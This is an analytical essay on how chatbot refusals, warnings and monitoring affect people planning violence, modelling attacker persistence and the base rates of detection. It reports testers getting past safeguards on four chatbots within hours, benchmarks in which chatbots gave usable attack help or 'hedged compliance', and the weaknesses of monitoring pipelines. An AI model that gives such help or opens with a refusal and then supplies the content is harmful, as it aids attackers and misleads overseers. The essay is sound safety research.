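Suppose ten people a year try to build a weapon without AI, and each has a 1% chance of success. A safeguarded chatbot makes the project look feasible, so 15 people try, but evading the safeguards takes so long that each still has only a 1% chance. Expected successes rise from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. If the number of attempts were fixed at ten, the model's estimate of uplift would be zero.

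The model can also underestimate how much protection a safeguard gives. A refusal on the first day may put someone off before they have spent two weeks on the project. That person never counts as an attempt, so the model's estimate would not include the effect of stopping them.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They let AI change four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. All four quantities contributed across the scenarios, and none dominated. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the results are a good reason not to assume that AI increases risk only by saving attackers time.

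In Clymer and colleagues' model, a chatbot affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. It could also raise D by suggesting a more damaging plan, or lengthen T by encouraging someone who would otherwise have given up. The second effect would be especially awkward, because the chatbot would be changing the distribution that determines whether its safeguards work.

The model also ties progress to the number of requests fulfilled. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) casts some doubt on this. In this randomised trial, novices did complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Those with access to language models varied enormously in how much they used them, and heavier users did not perform better. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, so this does not prove that extra answers were useless. But one good answer could matter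 more than 50 mediocre ones, and blocking half of someone's requests may not halve their progress.

The safeguards of mid-2025 may have taken little time to evade in some fields. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used several models on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses despite the safeguards. This figure is based on self-reports rather than measured hours, and some participants had experience testing models. Still, if E(r) is close to zero, safeguards add almost no time that could discourage attackers or expose them.

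### Attacks that need few requests

Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can lead to significant harm. Their formulas refer to making a pathogen, which is much more complicated than most violence and might require a novice to get answers for months.

If evading the safeguards in the illustrative attack takes one hour per request, an attacker who needs 100 answers spends 100 extra hours, while one who needs three spends only three. If the time attackers are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 hours, those three hours prevent about 6% of attacks. A 1% chance of detection in each hour stops about 3% of the attackers who never give up. Friction and exposure both weaken when an attacker needs few answers, because both depend on the added time.

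Adding an hour of work to each of the 17 questions that Livelsberger, the Las Vegas bomber, is known to have asked would have created only about a 16% chance of detecting him.

Shootings often need even less help. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined the FBI's files on 63 American attackers. Where the planning time was known, 77% had planned for a week or longer, but only 46% had spent that long preparing, which the study defined as obtaining the means for the attack. About a third already had a gun, and 73% had a known connection to the place they attacked. Someone who owns a gun and plans to attack their own workplace needs little help that a chatbot could refuse.

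These figures probably overstate how long shooters in general prepare, because the study excluded attacks that seemed spontaneous. The planning time was also unknown in nearly half the cases. Many of these attackers may not have spent the two weeks that count as an attempt in the safety case. A developer could correctly show that its safeguards keep the risk of novice-made pathogens low and still know almost nothing about how those safeguards affect shootings.

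### Estimating willingness to pay

The ideal data would come from following everyone who starts planning an attack and recording how much time they put in and when they give up. Even a small sample would help distinguish an exponential distribution from the Pareto law. Of 30 people who had reached 100 hours, about four would reach 200 if willingness to spend time were exponentially distributed, and about 15 would if it followed the Pareto law.

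Nobody has such data. Kaplan's plot durations come closest, but they measure the time until an attack or arrest, whichever came first. They also leave out everyone who gave up, as do the lists of known AI misusers. The police cut most of these plots short, so the scarcity of very long ones doesn't show that very few attackers are willing to work that long.

AI companies could collect better data by counting how many users keep asking for help with an attack after one refusal, after ten and after a week. They could then publish the resulting curve. But the most persistent users may be curious people who enjoy testing models, so companies would have to separate them from people who intend harm. Also, a user who stops asking may have given up, found another service or obtained what they needed.

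For now, developers have to rely on experts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used case studies, comparisons with other rare events and forecasts to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic and how many would be caught or stopped. He estimated that about 0.3 per million wet-lab biology PhDs would try in a given year. He also assumed that highly capable AI would increase the number of attempts, doubling the rate among people with an ordinary science degree from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

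He estimated that if AI gave strong help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The top of that range is almost 90 times the bottom. He also estimated how many people would try, but not how many hours each would spend before stopping, which is needed to estimate the tail of f(t).

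Consulting more experts will not necessarily narrow the range. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists for estimates in two rounds, with a discussion between them. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Estimates from language models simulating experts were often lower for the quantities and less uncertain, but they were not based on better data. The problem is worse in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened, while cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records.

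A developer can still use the model without knowing f(t). It can calculate the risk separately for an exponential distribution, a Pareto distribution and a distribution in which a small group never gives up, then check whether the decision to release changes. If release looks safe only under the exponential assumption, the developer is relying on attackers to give up.

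## What do refusals and warnings do to the person refused?

A user's chance of eventually getting a prohibited answer depends on s, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and q, the chance that they give up after a refusal. Developers can lower s by making models refuse more often, and they may be able to raise q by changing the message that replaces the answer. Three recent tests of chatbots give a rough idea of s, while the best evidence about q comes from warnings on fake pornography sites.

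### Five responses to a harmful request

| Response | What the user gets | What it is supposed to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | Nothing except the refusal | Whether the user has the information |
| Safe partial answer | General information without the dangerous details | Whether the user has the dangerous part, and how much reason they have to keep asking |
| Warning of consequences | A statement that the act is illegal, harmful or likely to be noticed | What the user expects to happen, or the excuse they are relying on |
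| Offer of help | A helpline, a therapist or some other human contact | The distress or anger behind the request |
| Ending the chat | A closed conversation | The momentum of a long exchange about violence |

Someone who asks about a poison might get a safe partial answer that covers the symptoms and the need for urgent treatment, but not how to make the poison or give it to someone. The same reply could include a warning and a helpline number.

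A person attacks if the value they expect, V, exceeds wC, where C is the cost and w is the weight they give it. A flat refusal raises C because the user has to look elsewhere. A warning can raise C by informing the user of a risk they didn't know about, or raise w by reminding an angry user of one they had forgotten. An offer of help is an attempt to lower V, so in principle it can work even on someone who doesn't care about cost at all. Ending a chat may also keep V from rising if the conversation has been making the user angrier.

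### How often chatbots refuse

Tech Against Terrorism built a benchmark for terrorist misuse and tested 27 models on it. The group used almost 2,500 requests according to its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), or more than 2,300 according to DW. About 32% of the answers gave an attacker usable help, which the group defines as help beyond what a web search easily finds.

Full refusals made up 57% of the responses. Another 15% were "hedged compliance", in which the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. Counting refusals by their opening words would have given a refusal rate of 72%. Hedged compliance looks like a safe partial answer, but it doesn't withhold the content that the model refused to give.

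Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The other 25 gave usable help about 27% of the time, assuming that every model counts equally and every compliant answer was usable.

The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. Known lone attackers mostly chose simple weapons, so refusals were least common in some of the areas where those attackers would have asked for help. This matters less for knives than for chemicals, since a knife attacker needs little advice, and a model that refused every question about knives would also refuse ordinary questions from cooks.

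Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of its 151 use cases. Longer conversations could well produce more help. But models might refuse the untested use cases more or less often than the 26 tested. An average over 27 models is also a poor guide to what most people encounter, since most people use a few popular chatbots.

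The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of 720 responses and discouraged violence in 12%.

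The ten chatbots discouraged violence in an average of 12% of their responses, but Claude's rate of 76% raised that average. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged only about 5%. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude often included a suicide-prevention or crisis line when it refused. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

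Chatbots sometimes offered help and gave the harmful answer too. A helpline number does little good in the same message as the advice the user wanted. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence*, a summary of CNN's reporting, notes that the other nine chatbots often included crisis-support language in their replies, although eight of the ten gave detailed advice on targets or weapons more than half the time.

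CCDH's 75% and Tech Against Terrorism's 32% come from tests that measured different things. CCDH counted answers such as school maps and politicians' office addresses, which seem harmless without the signs of violence earlier in the conversation, so it was largely testing whether chatbots connected the requests to those signs. Gizmodo thought the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The results are also a year old. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test.

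Neither test shows what happens when a user keeps trying after a refusal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, came closer to testing this in spring 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public in November, GAO staff picked the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

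All four platforms responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO's staff got past these safeguards each time and had an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. GAO acknowledges the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

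GAO's staff behaved like attackers who never give up (q = 0). Four tests are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and GAO notes that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. A novice would also not have the experts who told GAO that its plans were sound. But the tests are good evidence that a safeguard can detect and refuse a request and still fail against someone willing to spend a day on it.

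In the persistence model, at the benchmark's average s of 32%, a user with a 50% chance of giving up after each refusal eventually gets the answer about 48% of the time, compared with about 98% for a user with a 1% chance of giving up. For explosives, where s is at most about 20%, the figures are at most about 33% and 96%. The model may make safeguards look weaker than they are, but more refusals would still protect mostly against users who are inclined to stop, so the value of a refusal depends heavily on how common those users are.

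### Warnings on fake pornography sites

The best experiments on warnings come from Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, including Richard Wortley, who developed the idea of precipitators. They wanted to know whether a warning could stop people from looking at sexual images of children. They could not legally or ethically offer such images, so they advertised "barely legal" pornography, which supposedly showed women just over the legal age.

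According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime-prevention programmes, the researchers built a working bodybuilding website and advertised it on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. It carried fake advertisements for a pornography site. Men who clicked on one went either straight to the pornography site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. Anyone who then tried to enter saw a message that the site was down for maintenance. The men did not know they were in an experiment.

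In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 419 men to see one of four warnings or none. At the entrance page, 27% of the men who saw no warning turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the warning. The two most effective warnings were that police could trace users' IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and that the material might be illegal. Warnings about harm to the viewer or to the women in the pictures deterred fewer men. The 11-percentage-point difference between the least effective warning and no warning could be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 men.

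A second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022), tested 528 people who had clicked on an offer of free pornography in return for uploading their own sexual pictures of a woman. Uploading these pictures is closer to AI misuse because it would harm someone the user probably knows. A third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), returned to "barely legal" pornography with 474 men and compared a threat with a message encouraging them to seek therapy.

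The last column below is the share of people who turned back because of the warning, out of those who would have tried to enter without it. In the first row, it is (73 − 48) / 73, or 34%.

| Trial | Warning | Tried to enter with no warning | Tried to enter after the warning | Would-be entrants who turned back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | The material may be illegal and lead to arrest | 73% | 48% | 34% |
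| 2022 | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 60% | 43% | 28% |
| 2022 | The same, with an animation of a man being arrested | 60% | 38% | 37% |
| 2024 | Deterrent message with an image | About 75% | 35% | 53% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic message with an image | About 75% | 47% | 37% |

Messages that took a few seconds to read turned back between a quarter and a half of the people who would otherwise have clicked through to the pornography. That is a large effect for such a small intervention, and it appeared in all three trials. The 2024 result is especially relevant to chatbots because a message about getting help worked without a threat. But Prichard and colleagues measured whether the men clicked through, not whether any of them went on to get therapy.

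Some of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the words. Every warned group saw an extra screen, and no group saw a blank or neutral one. If a message about arrest really works better than one about harm, the words matter somewhat, but the groups are too small to separate the two influences precisely.

The trials also don't show where people went next. The researchers counted clicks only on their own site, and a man who clicked "exit" could then have opened another pornography site. CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective" at reducing access to child sexual abuse material, but neither of the two trials behind that rating offered any such material or measured whether people found it elsewhere. The rating is too generous, because the trials show only that warnings put people off one page of mostly legal material.

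Most of these men were probably bored, curious or aroused rather than committed offenders, since they had clicked on an advertisement on a website about muscle development. They resemble someone who impulsively asks an image generator for a fake sexual picture of a former partner far more than they resemble the Las Vegas bomber. Almost half of the men who read that the material could lead to their arrest still tried to enter, even though they had much less invested than someone who has planned an attack for months.

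As a rough illustration, suppose that 5% of attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguard succeed, and that a warning raises a user's chance of giving up from 27% to 52%, as the illegality message did. The user's chance of eventually getting the answer falls from about 16% to 9%. If the warning also roughly doubled a determined user's chance of giving up, but from 1% to 2%, that user would still get the answer most of the time, with the chance falling from 84% to 72%.

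### Warnings and diversions on real services

Pornhub's British site took the same approach in 2022 with a chatbot called reThink. When a user searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse, a warning appeared and the chatbot offered a confidential helpline. In a 2024 evaluation, University of Tasmania researchers, including Prichard, found that such searches declined while the chatbot was running and that most sessions with one warning contained no second such search.

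This is better evidence about real offenders than a fake advertisement can provide, but weaker evidence of cause and effect, because no randomly chosen group of users went without the warning. Users who stopped searching on Pornhub may have gone to another site. The chatbot appeared millions of times, but users clicked through to the helpline's website only hundreds of times. If the chatbot did reduce searches, the interruption and the warning probably caused most of the reduction. For most users, then, an offer of help may act mainly as a reason to stop.

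The Redirect Method offers people other content instead of a warning. Jigsaw, a Google unit, and Moonshot developed it for people searching for Islamic State material. Advertisements beside the search results linked to existing videos that undermined the group's propaganda, such as testimony from people who had lived under its rule. In an eight-week pilot, about 320,000 people watched more than half a million minutes of video, an average of a little over a minute and a half per person.

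Those figures show that people will click on the alternative, but not that it changes their minds. Some of the viewers were probably students, journalists or opponents of the group. A 2018 evaluation by RAND, a research institute, also relied on how many people saw and clicked on the advertisements, which cannot show whether anyone became less extreme or later went back to the propaganda. Like the Redirect Method, a safe partial answer gives the user something other than a refusal, and we lack the same evidence about what users do next.

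### What OpenAI changed in late 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to questions about violence, and planned to start introducing them over the following weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and attackers, even when the details are available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

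These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so OpenAI does not have to work out who is dangerous, and nobody has grounds to feel singled out. The limits cannot keep the information from a determined person, who can read old news stories, but they may do more to reduce motive. Someone who wants notoriety could treat a detailed comparison of attacks as a ranking to climb, and the comparison is also what Wortley calls a prompt, something that brings the act to mind. The limits disadvantage historians, journalists and other people with good reasons to ask.

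ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This addresses the weakness that CCDH found, in which a chatbot answers a request for a map without considering the threats that came before it. The change will work best on people who reveal their anger to the chatbot, as many distressed users do. It will do little about someone who asks only bland questions, such as the Las Vegas bomber's question about where to buy fireworks.

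Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even when they have shown no sign of violent intent. That makes some sense, because many recent plotters were under 18 and a 15-year-old has fewer legitimate uses for such details than an adult. But the restriction depends on OpenAI correctly estimating users' ages.

OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT close a conversation if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with badly hurting someone, as Constantin reports. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The user can easily open another chat after one is closed, but closing it breaks off an exchange that may be making them angrier. A pause of a few days would be more like a waiting period for a handgun.

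Ending a chat may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. How useful it is probably depends on what the last screen shows. The therapeutic messages in the 2024 trial are a reason to include a human contact there, since they discouraged people without threatening them. However, the men who saw those messages were looking for pornography, not thinking about killing someone.

OpenAI has published no results showing whether any of these changes reduce violence, or even whether users stop asking. It has promised a report every six months covering "the effectiveness of our safeguards" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The first is due in early 2027 and covers July to December 2026, so it can include at most about two months with the new measures. OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as how many chats ChatGPT ended. That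 count wouldn't show much by itself, because it would rise if more users became fixated on violence or if the system got better at noticing them.

### Does refusal provoke people?

Refusals and warnings could also backfire if curious users treat them as a puzzle to solve or aggrieved users take them as another insult. Hayward's discussion of joyriders makes the first reaction plausible, and Wortley listed frustration among the things that can provoke an offence.

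The warning trials partly test whether warnings provoke people. In the 2021 trial, 27% of the men who saw no warning turned back, so a message that annoyed or intrigued such men could have drawn some of them in. But every warned group had fewer entrants than the control group, so if a warning did provoke a few men, it discouraged many more. The banner shown to computer intruders similarly shortened their visits but did not stop them.

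But these results are averages, which could easily hide a small defiant minority. A chatbot's refusal is also a more interesting puzzle than a warning the user can dismiss with one click, because the information is apparently there and the user only has to find the right words. Each refusal gives a person who enjoys the puzzle another chance to try. This is a reason to keep refusals short and dull, and to avoid hinting at how close the user came, though nobody seems to have tested whether dull refusals make hobbyists lose interest.

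*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds to the evidence that flat refusals irritate people. In the study, 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable details, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made very little difference to how they felt about the response.

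That last result matters because a provider usually doesn't know the user's motive. It suggests that a chatbot could give the same style of partial answer to a novelist and a suspicious stranger without annoying one much more than the other. But the study measured what people thought of a response, not whether they asked again, became angrier at anyone else or hurt someone. Few of its participants were likely to be planning an attack. Being annoyed with ChatGPT is also very different from being violent, and I don't expect a polite partial answer to resolve a grievance that has lasted for years.

 

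Unlike flat refusals, partial answers may also give away too much. Suppose that a friendlier style raises a user's chance of giving up after each failed attempt from 50% to 60%, but the extra detail raises each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 10%. The user's chance of eventually getting the dangerous answer rises from about 10% to 16%. The 15% of benchmark responses that began with a refusal and then supplied the content suggest that this problem is realistic. If an answer could help someone kill many people, a developer should accept the irritation and refuse outright. For most other requests, including many about knives, poisons and past attacks, a careful partial answer is probably better.

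AI companies could settle much of this themselves by randomly varying the wording of refusals, with and without a warning or a helpline, and counting how many users ask again within an hour, a day and a week. The test would have to use only requests that the model refuses under every version, so that nobody gets dangerous help. It couldn't follow users to another company's chatbot, but it would measure q among people refused by an AI model, instead of inferring it from young men on a bodybuilding site.

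## Can monitoring find them in time?

Unlike refusals and threats, monitoring doesn't depend on the user giving up or being afraid. Someone willing to spend 1,000 hours on an attack and die in it can still type something that reveals the plan, and each extra hour of work gives the provider another chance to notice. The hard part is identifying that person in time among everyone else who talks about violence.

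Expressive offenders, who act out of despair or a wish for attention, may be easier to detect than profit-seekers. A fraudster wants to repeat the scam and gains nothing by telling outsiders about it, but someone planning a single expressive attack has less reason to keep quiet. Researchers call it leakage when attackers tell others what they intend to do.

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, examined whether 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States had told anyone beforehand that they meant to do harm. Of the 121 who had been suicidal before the attack or intended to die in it, 64 (53%) had told someone, compared with 15 of the 47 (32%) who were not suicidal. The shooters whom prison was least likely to deter were therefore more likely to reveal their intent. The data include no fraudsters,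 and a fraud ring can give itself away in other ways, such as by sending hundreds of nearly identical messages.

### What lone attackers tell other people

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. But their attacks and plots were rarely sudden or impulsive, and other people generally knew something about the offender's grievance, ideology or intent. In 64% of cases, family and friends knew that the person specifically intended to engage in terrorism (reported in Rose and Morrison, 2021, *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*).

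Later studies found that leakage is common, but their estimates differ. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman and colleagues found that 55 lone actors were generally poor at secrecy and let slip their motives or capabilities months or even years in advance. Ellis and Pantucci (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, found much less leakage among 120 cases across Europe.

| Study | Sample | What others learned beforehand | Share of cases |
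| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists | Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| The same | The same | Specific intent (known to family and friends) | 64% |
| The same | The same | Details of the preparation | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone-actor terrorists | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 European lone actors | Extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
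| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters | An intention to do harm | 46% |

Ellis and Pantucci counted extreme views as well as intentions, so a narrower definition doesn't explain their low figure, but thinner public records might. All of these studies rely largely on public sources, and journalists may never report what an attacker's relatives heard. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used non-public data on British cases and found that the vast majority of attackers showed a grievance, a growing intent to act, increasing capability and planning. However, investigators can find such signs after an arrest even if nobody could see them beforehand.

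Much of this leakage would never reach an AI company. Of the 79 shooters who leaked in Peterson and colleagues' data, 52 did so in person and only ten online. The data go back to 1966, so the online share is probably higher today. Among 31 American cases inspired by Islamic State, Rose and Morrison found that people tended to express support for the group in writing and online, but more often disclosed their intent and attack details by speaking to people they thought were sympathisers.

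These percentages also describe how many attackers leak their intentions, while a provider needs to know how many people who say such things will attack. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked 706 members of the public direct questions about sensitive behaviour, and 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. Lone-actor terrorists had done so significantly more often, but no single factor easily distinguished them from the public.

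Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and that 64% of planners and 12.8% of everyone else say they want to hurt someone. A person who says this is five times as likely as the average person to be a planner, but the chance is still only about five in a million. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different questions, but better measurements would have to change it enormously to make one such statement good evidence of a planned attack.

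### Eight warning behaviours

The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues look for patterns of behaviour instead of single statements. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) defines eight "warning behaviours" that may show a growing risk of planned violence. The last column below is a guess at what each might look like to an AI provider.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Possible sign in a chat |
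| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Questions about weapons, targets and routes |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate | The same enemy in chat after chat |
| Identification | A wish to be a warrior or to resemble earlier attackers | Admiring questions about past attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the plan, often to test oneself | None, unless the user describes it |
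| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target, usually in the last hours, days or weeks | A sudden increase in related questions |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | A stated intention |
| Last resort | Signs of desperation and a belief that violence is necessary now | Talk of having no choice or no time left |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police | A request for help in writing one |

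These eight warning behaviours are part of the TRAP-18, a checklist for professionals who assess possible terrorists. Its other ten items are longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career. The checklist's working hypothesis is that a single warning behaviour calls for actively managing the case, while the longer-term characteristics alone call only for monitoring.

Meloy and Gill tested the checklist on 111 lone-actor terrorists and found leakage in 85% of them, more than any other item. Many of these people were probably also in Gill's earlier sample, so this is not really an independent replication. In a comparison that Rose and Morrison describe, five of the eight behaviours were significantly more common among school shooters than among other students who had caused concern, but leakage was not one of them. Students often cause concern because of something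 they said, so leakage may bring students to attention without showing which of them are dangerous.

Meloy and Gill also compared 67 attackers who succeeded with 44 whom the police stopped. Investigators could identify planning or preparation in 93% of the stopped cases and 72% of the successful ones. The successful attackers were more fixated, depended less on like-minded online communities, and were less likely to have had a lasting sexual relationship. Guldimann and Meloy suggest that a person without a partner has nobody close enough to discover the plan and disrupt it. An AI provider could be most useful in such cases, because an isolated person may still confide in a chatbot.

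### How OpenAI monitors ChatGPT

OpenAI described its monitoring process in April 2026. Automated systems first look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that users can report content.

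OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own but more worrying as part of a long conversation or a series of conversations.

Trained staff then examine each flagged account or conversation, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or escalate it. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the overall risk. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. A case can meet that test even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

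The New Republic criticises OpenAI's threat categories for being much vaguer about lone actors. Some flexibility makes sense, since more than half of the leaks in Peterson and colleagues' data were about violence in general and not a specific shooting. But OpenAI's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so although its sequence of steps is sensible, outsiders can't tell how well the steps work.

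Monitoring can detect attackers early. OpenAI's system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker about eight months before the shooting, though the company did not alert the police. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) describes another case, in which a user in Florida allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly, starting in March 2026, that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which notified local police in May, about two months after the messages began. If he had planned to attack in April, the warning would have reached the police too late.

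### One thousand planners among a billion users

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. An automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

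| Stage | Planners | Other users | Share who are planners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by human reviewers | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

The detector is wrong about more than 99% of the people it flags. After human review, the odds are close to even. In general, if π is the share of users who are planning violence, d the share of planners who get through both stages, and e the share of other users who do, the chance that a remaining case is a real planner is

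πd / (πd + (1 − π)e)

Here π is one in a million, d is 0.81, and e is also one in a million (0.0001 × 0.01). Most of the remaining cases will be real only if the combined false-alarm rate, e, is below the share of planners among users, π, which is a very demanding standard.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of planners on the final list more than catching more planners does. A detector that caught 99% of planners would leave 891 planners and 1,000 innocent people on the list, so 47% would be planners. Halving the false alarms instead would leave 810 planners and 500 innocent people, or 62%. If there were only 100 planners to begin with, the list would contain 81 of them and about 1,000 innocent people, or 7%.

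The example probably overestimates the reviewers. It assumes they can dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but these cases already looked dangerous enough to trigger the detector, and a realistic murder scene may fool the reviewers too. If reviewers kept 5% of the false alarms, only 14% of the final list would be planners.

The review workload depends on the period that the false-alarm rate covers. At 15 minutes per case, 100,900 cases would take about 13 full-time reviewers a year to check. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 every week, there would be 5.2 million false alarms a year and the company would need about 650 reviewers. It could afford that, but a backlog would delay reviews. If review took a week and a fifth of the planners attacked before it finished, reviewers would find about 650 of the 810 planners in time.

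Guldimann and Meloy accept that terrorism is too rare for anyone to predict accurately who will attack. They argue that prevention doesn't require such predictions, just as doctors can protect people at high risk from a virus without knowing which of them would have fallen ill. This argument is good if the intervention is mild and useful even to someone who would never have attacked, but poor if it is a police raid, because more than half of the people on the final list have done nothing.

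### Fiction, venting and research

The false alarms are hard to remove because harmless people write the same things as dangerous ones. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) that current models cannot reliably tell whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. His example is a novelist working through a murder plot. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, points in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) to researchers who write credible threats to see how chatbots handle them.

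Researchers who label old chats face the same problem without any time pressure. The instructions in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) for identifying intent to harm others exclude fiction, roleplay, video games, metaphors and past intentions. The label is still very broad, and one matching example is a short outburst wishing death on a group of people, with no named victim, weapon or date. Flagging chats this way would find far more people who are angry than people who are planning an attack.

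Asking the user may not settle the matter either. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user, who had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle, later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither detained nor charged him. He may well have been joking, but *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that leakage can take the form of a joke, so joking doesn't rule out a plan.

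A long chat gives reviewers more context than a search history. Marple, who also worked at Google, calls a search for how to bomb something "extremely cryptic", whereas a conversation often includes the user's reasons for asking. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, says that investigators also look at where users live, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. These checks probably remove many false alarms, but they also mean looking further into the lives of people, most of whom are innocent.

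### Telling a chatbot and telling a friend

The leakage studies are about people who told other people about their plans. No published study has followed users who told a chatbot about a violent plan to see how many acted on it, so we can't assume the 64% figure applies to ChatGPT.

A conversation with a chatbot may not count as leakage. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* counts behaviour as leakage only if a third party who might disapprove can observe it in time to intervene. A chat meets that definition if the provider's staff may read it, but the user may feel that they are talking to nobody. Telling a friend risks an argument or a call to the police, so people may not do it lightly, while typing the same words to a chatbot feels free of those risks. More people who are planning violence may therefore confess to a chatbot than to a friend, but so may many more people who are only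 angry, and the value of the signal depends on which group grows faster.

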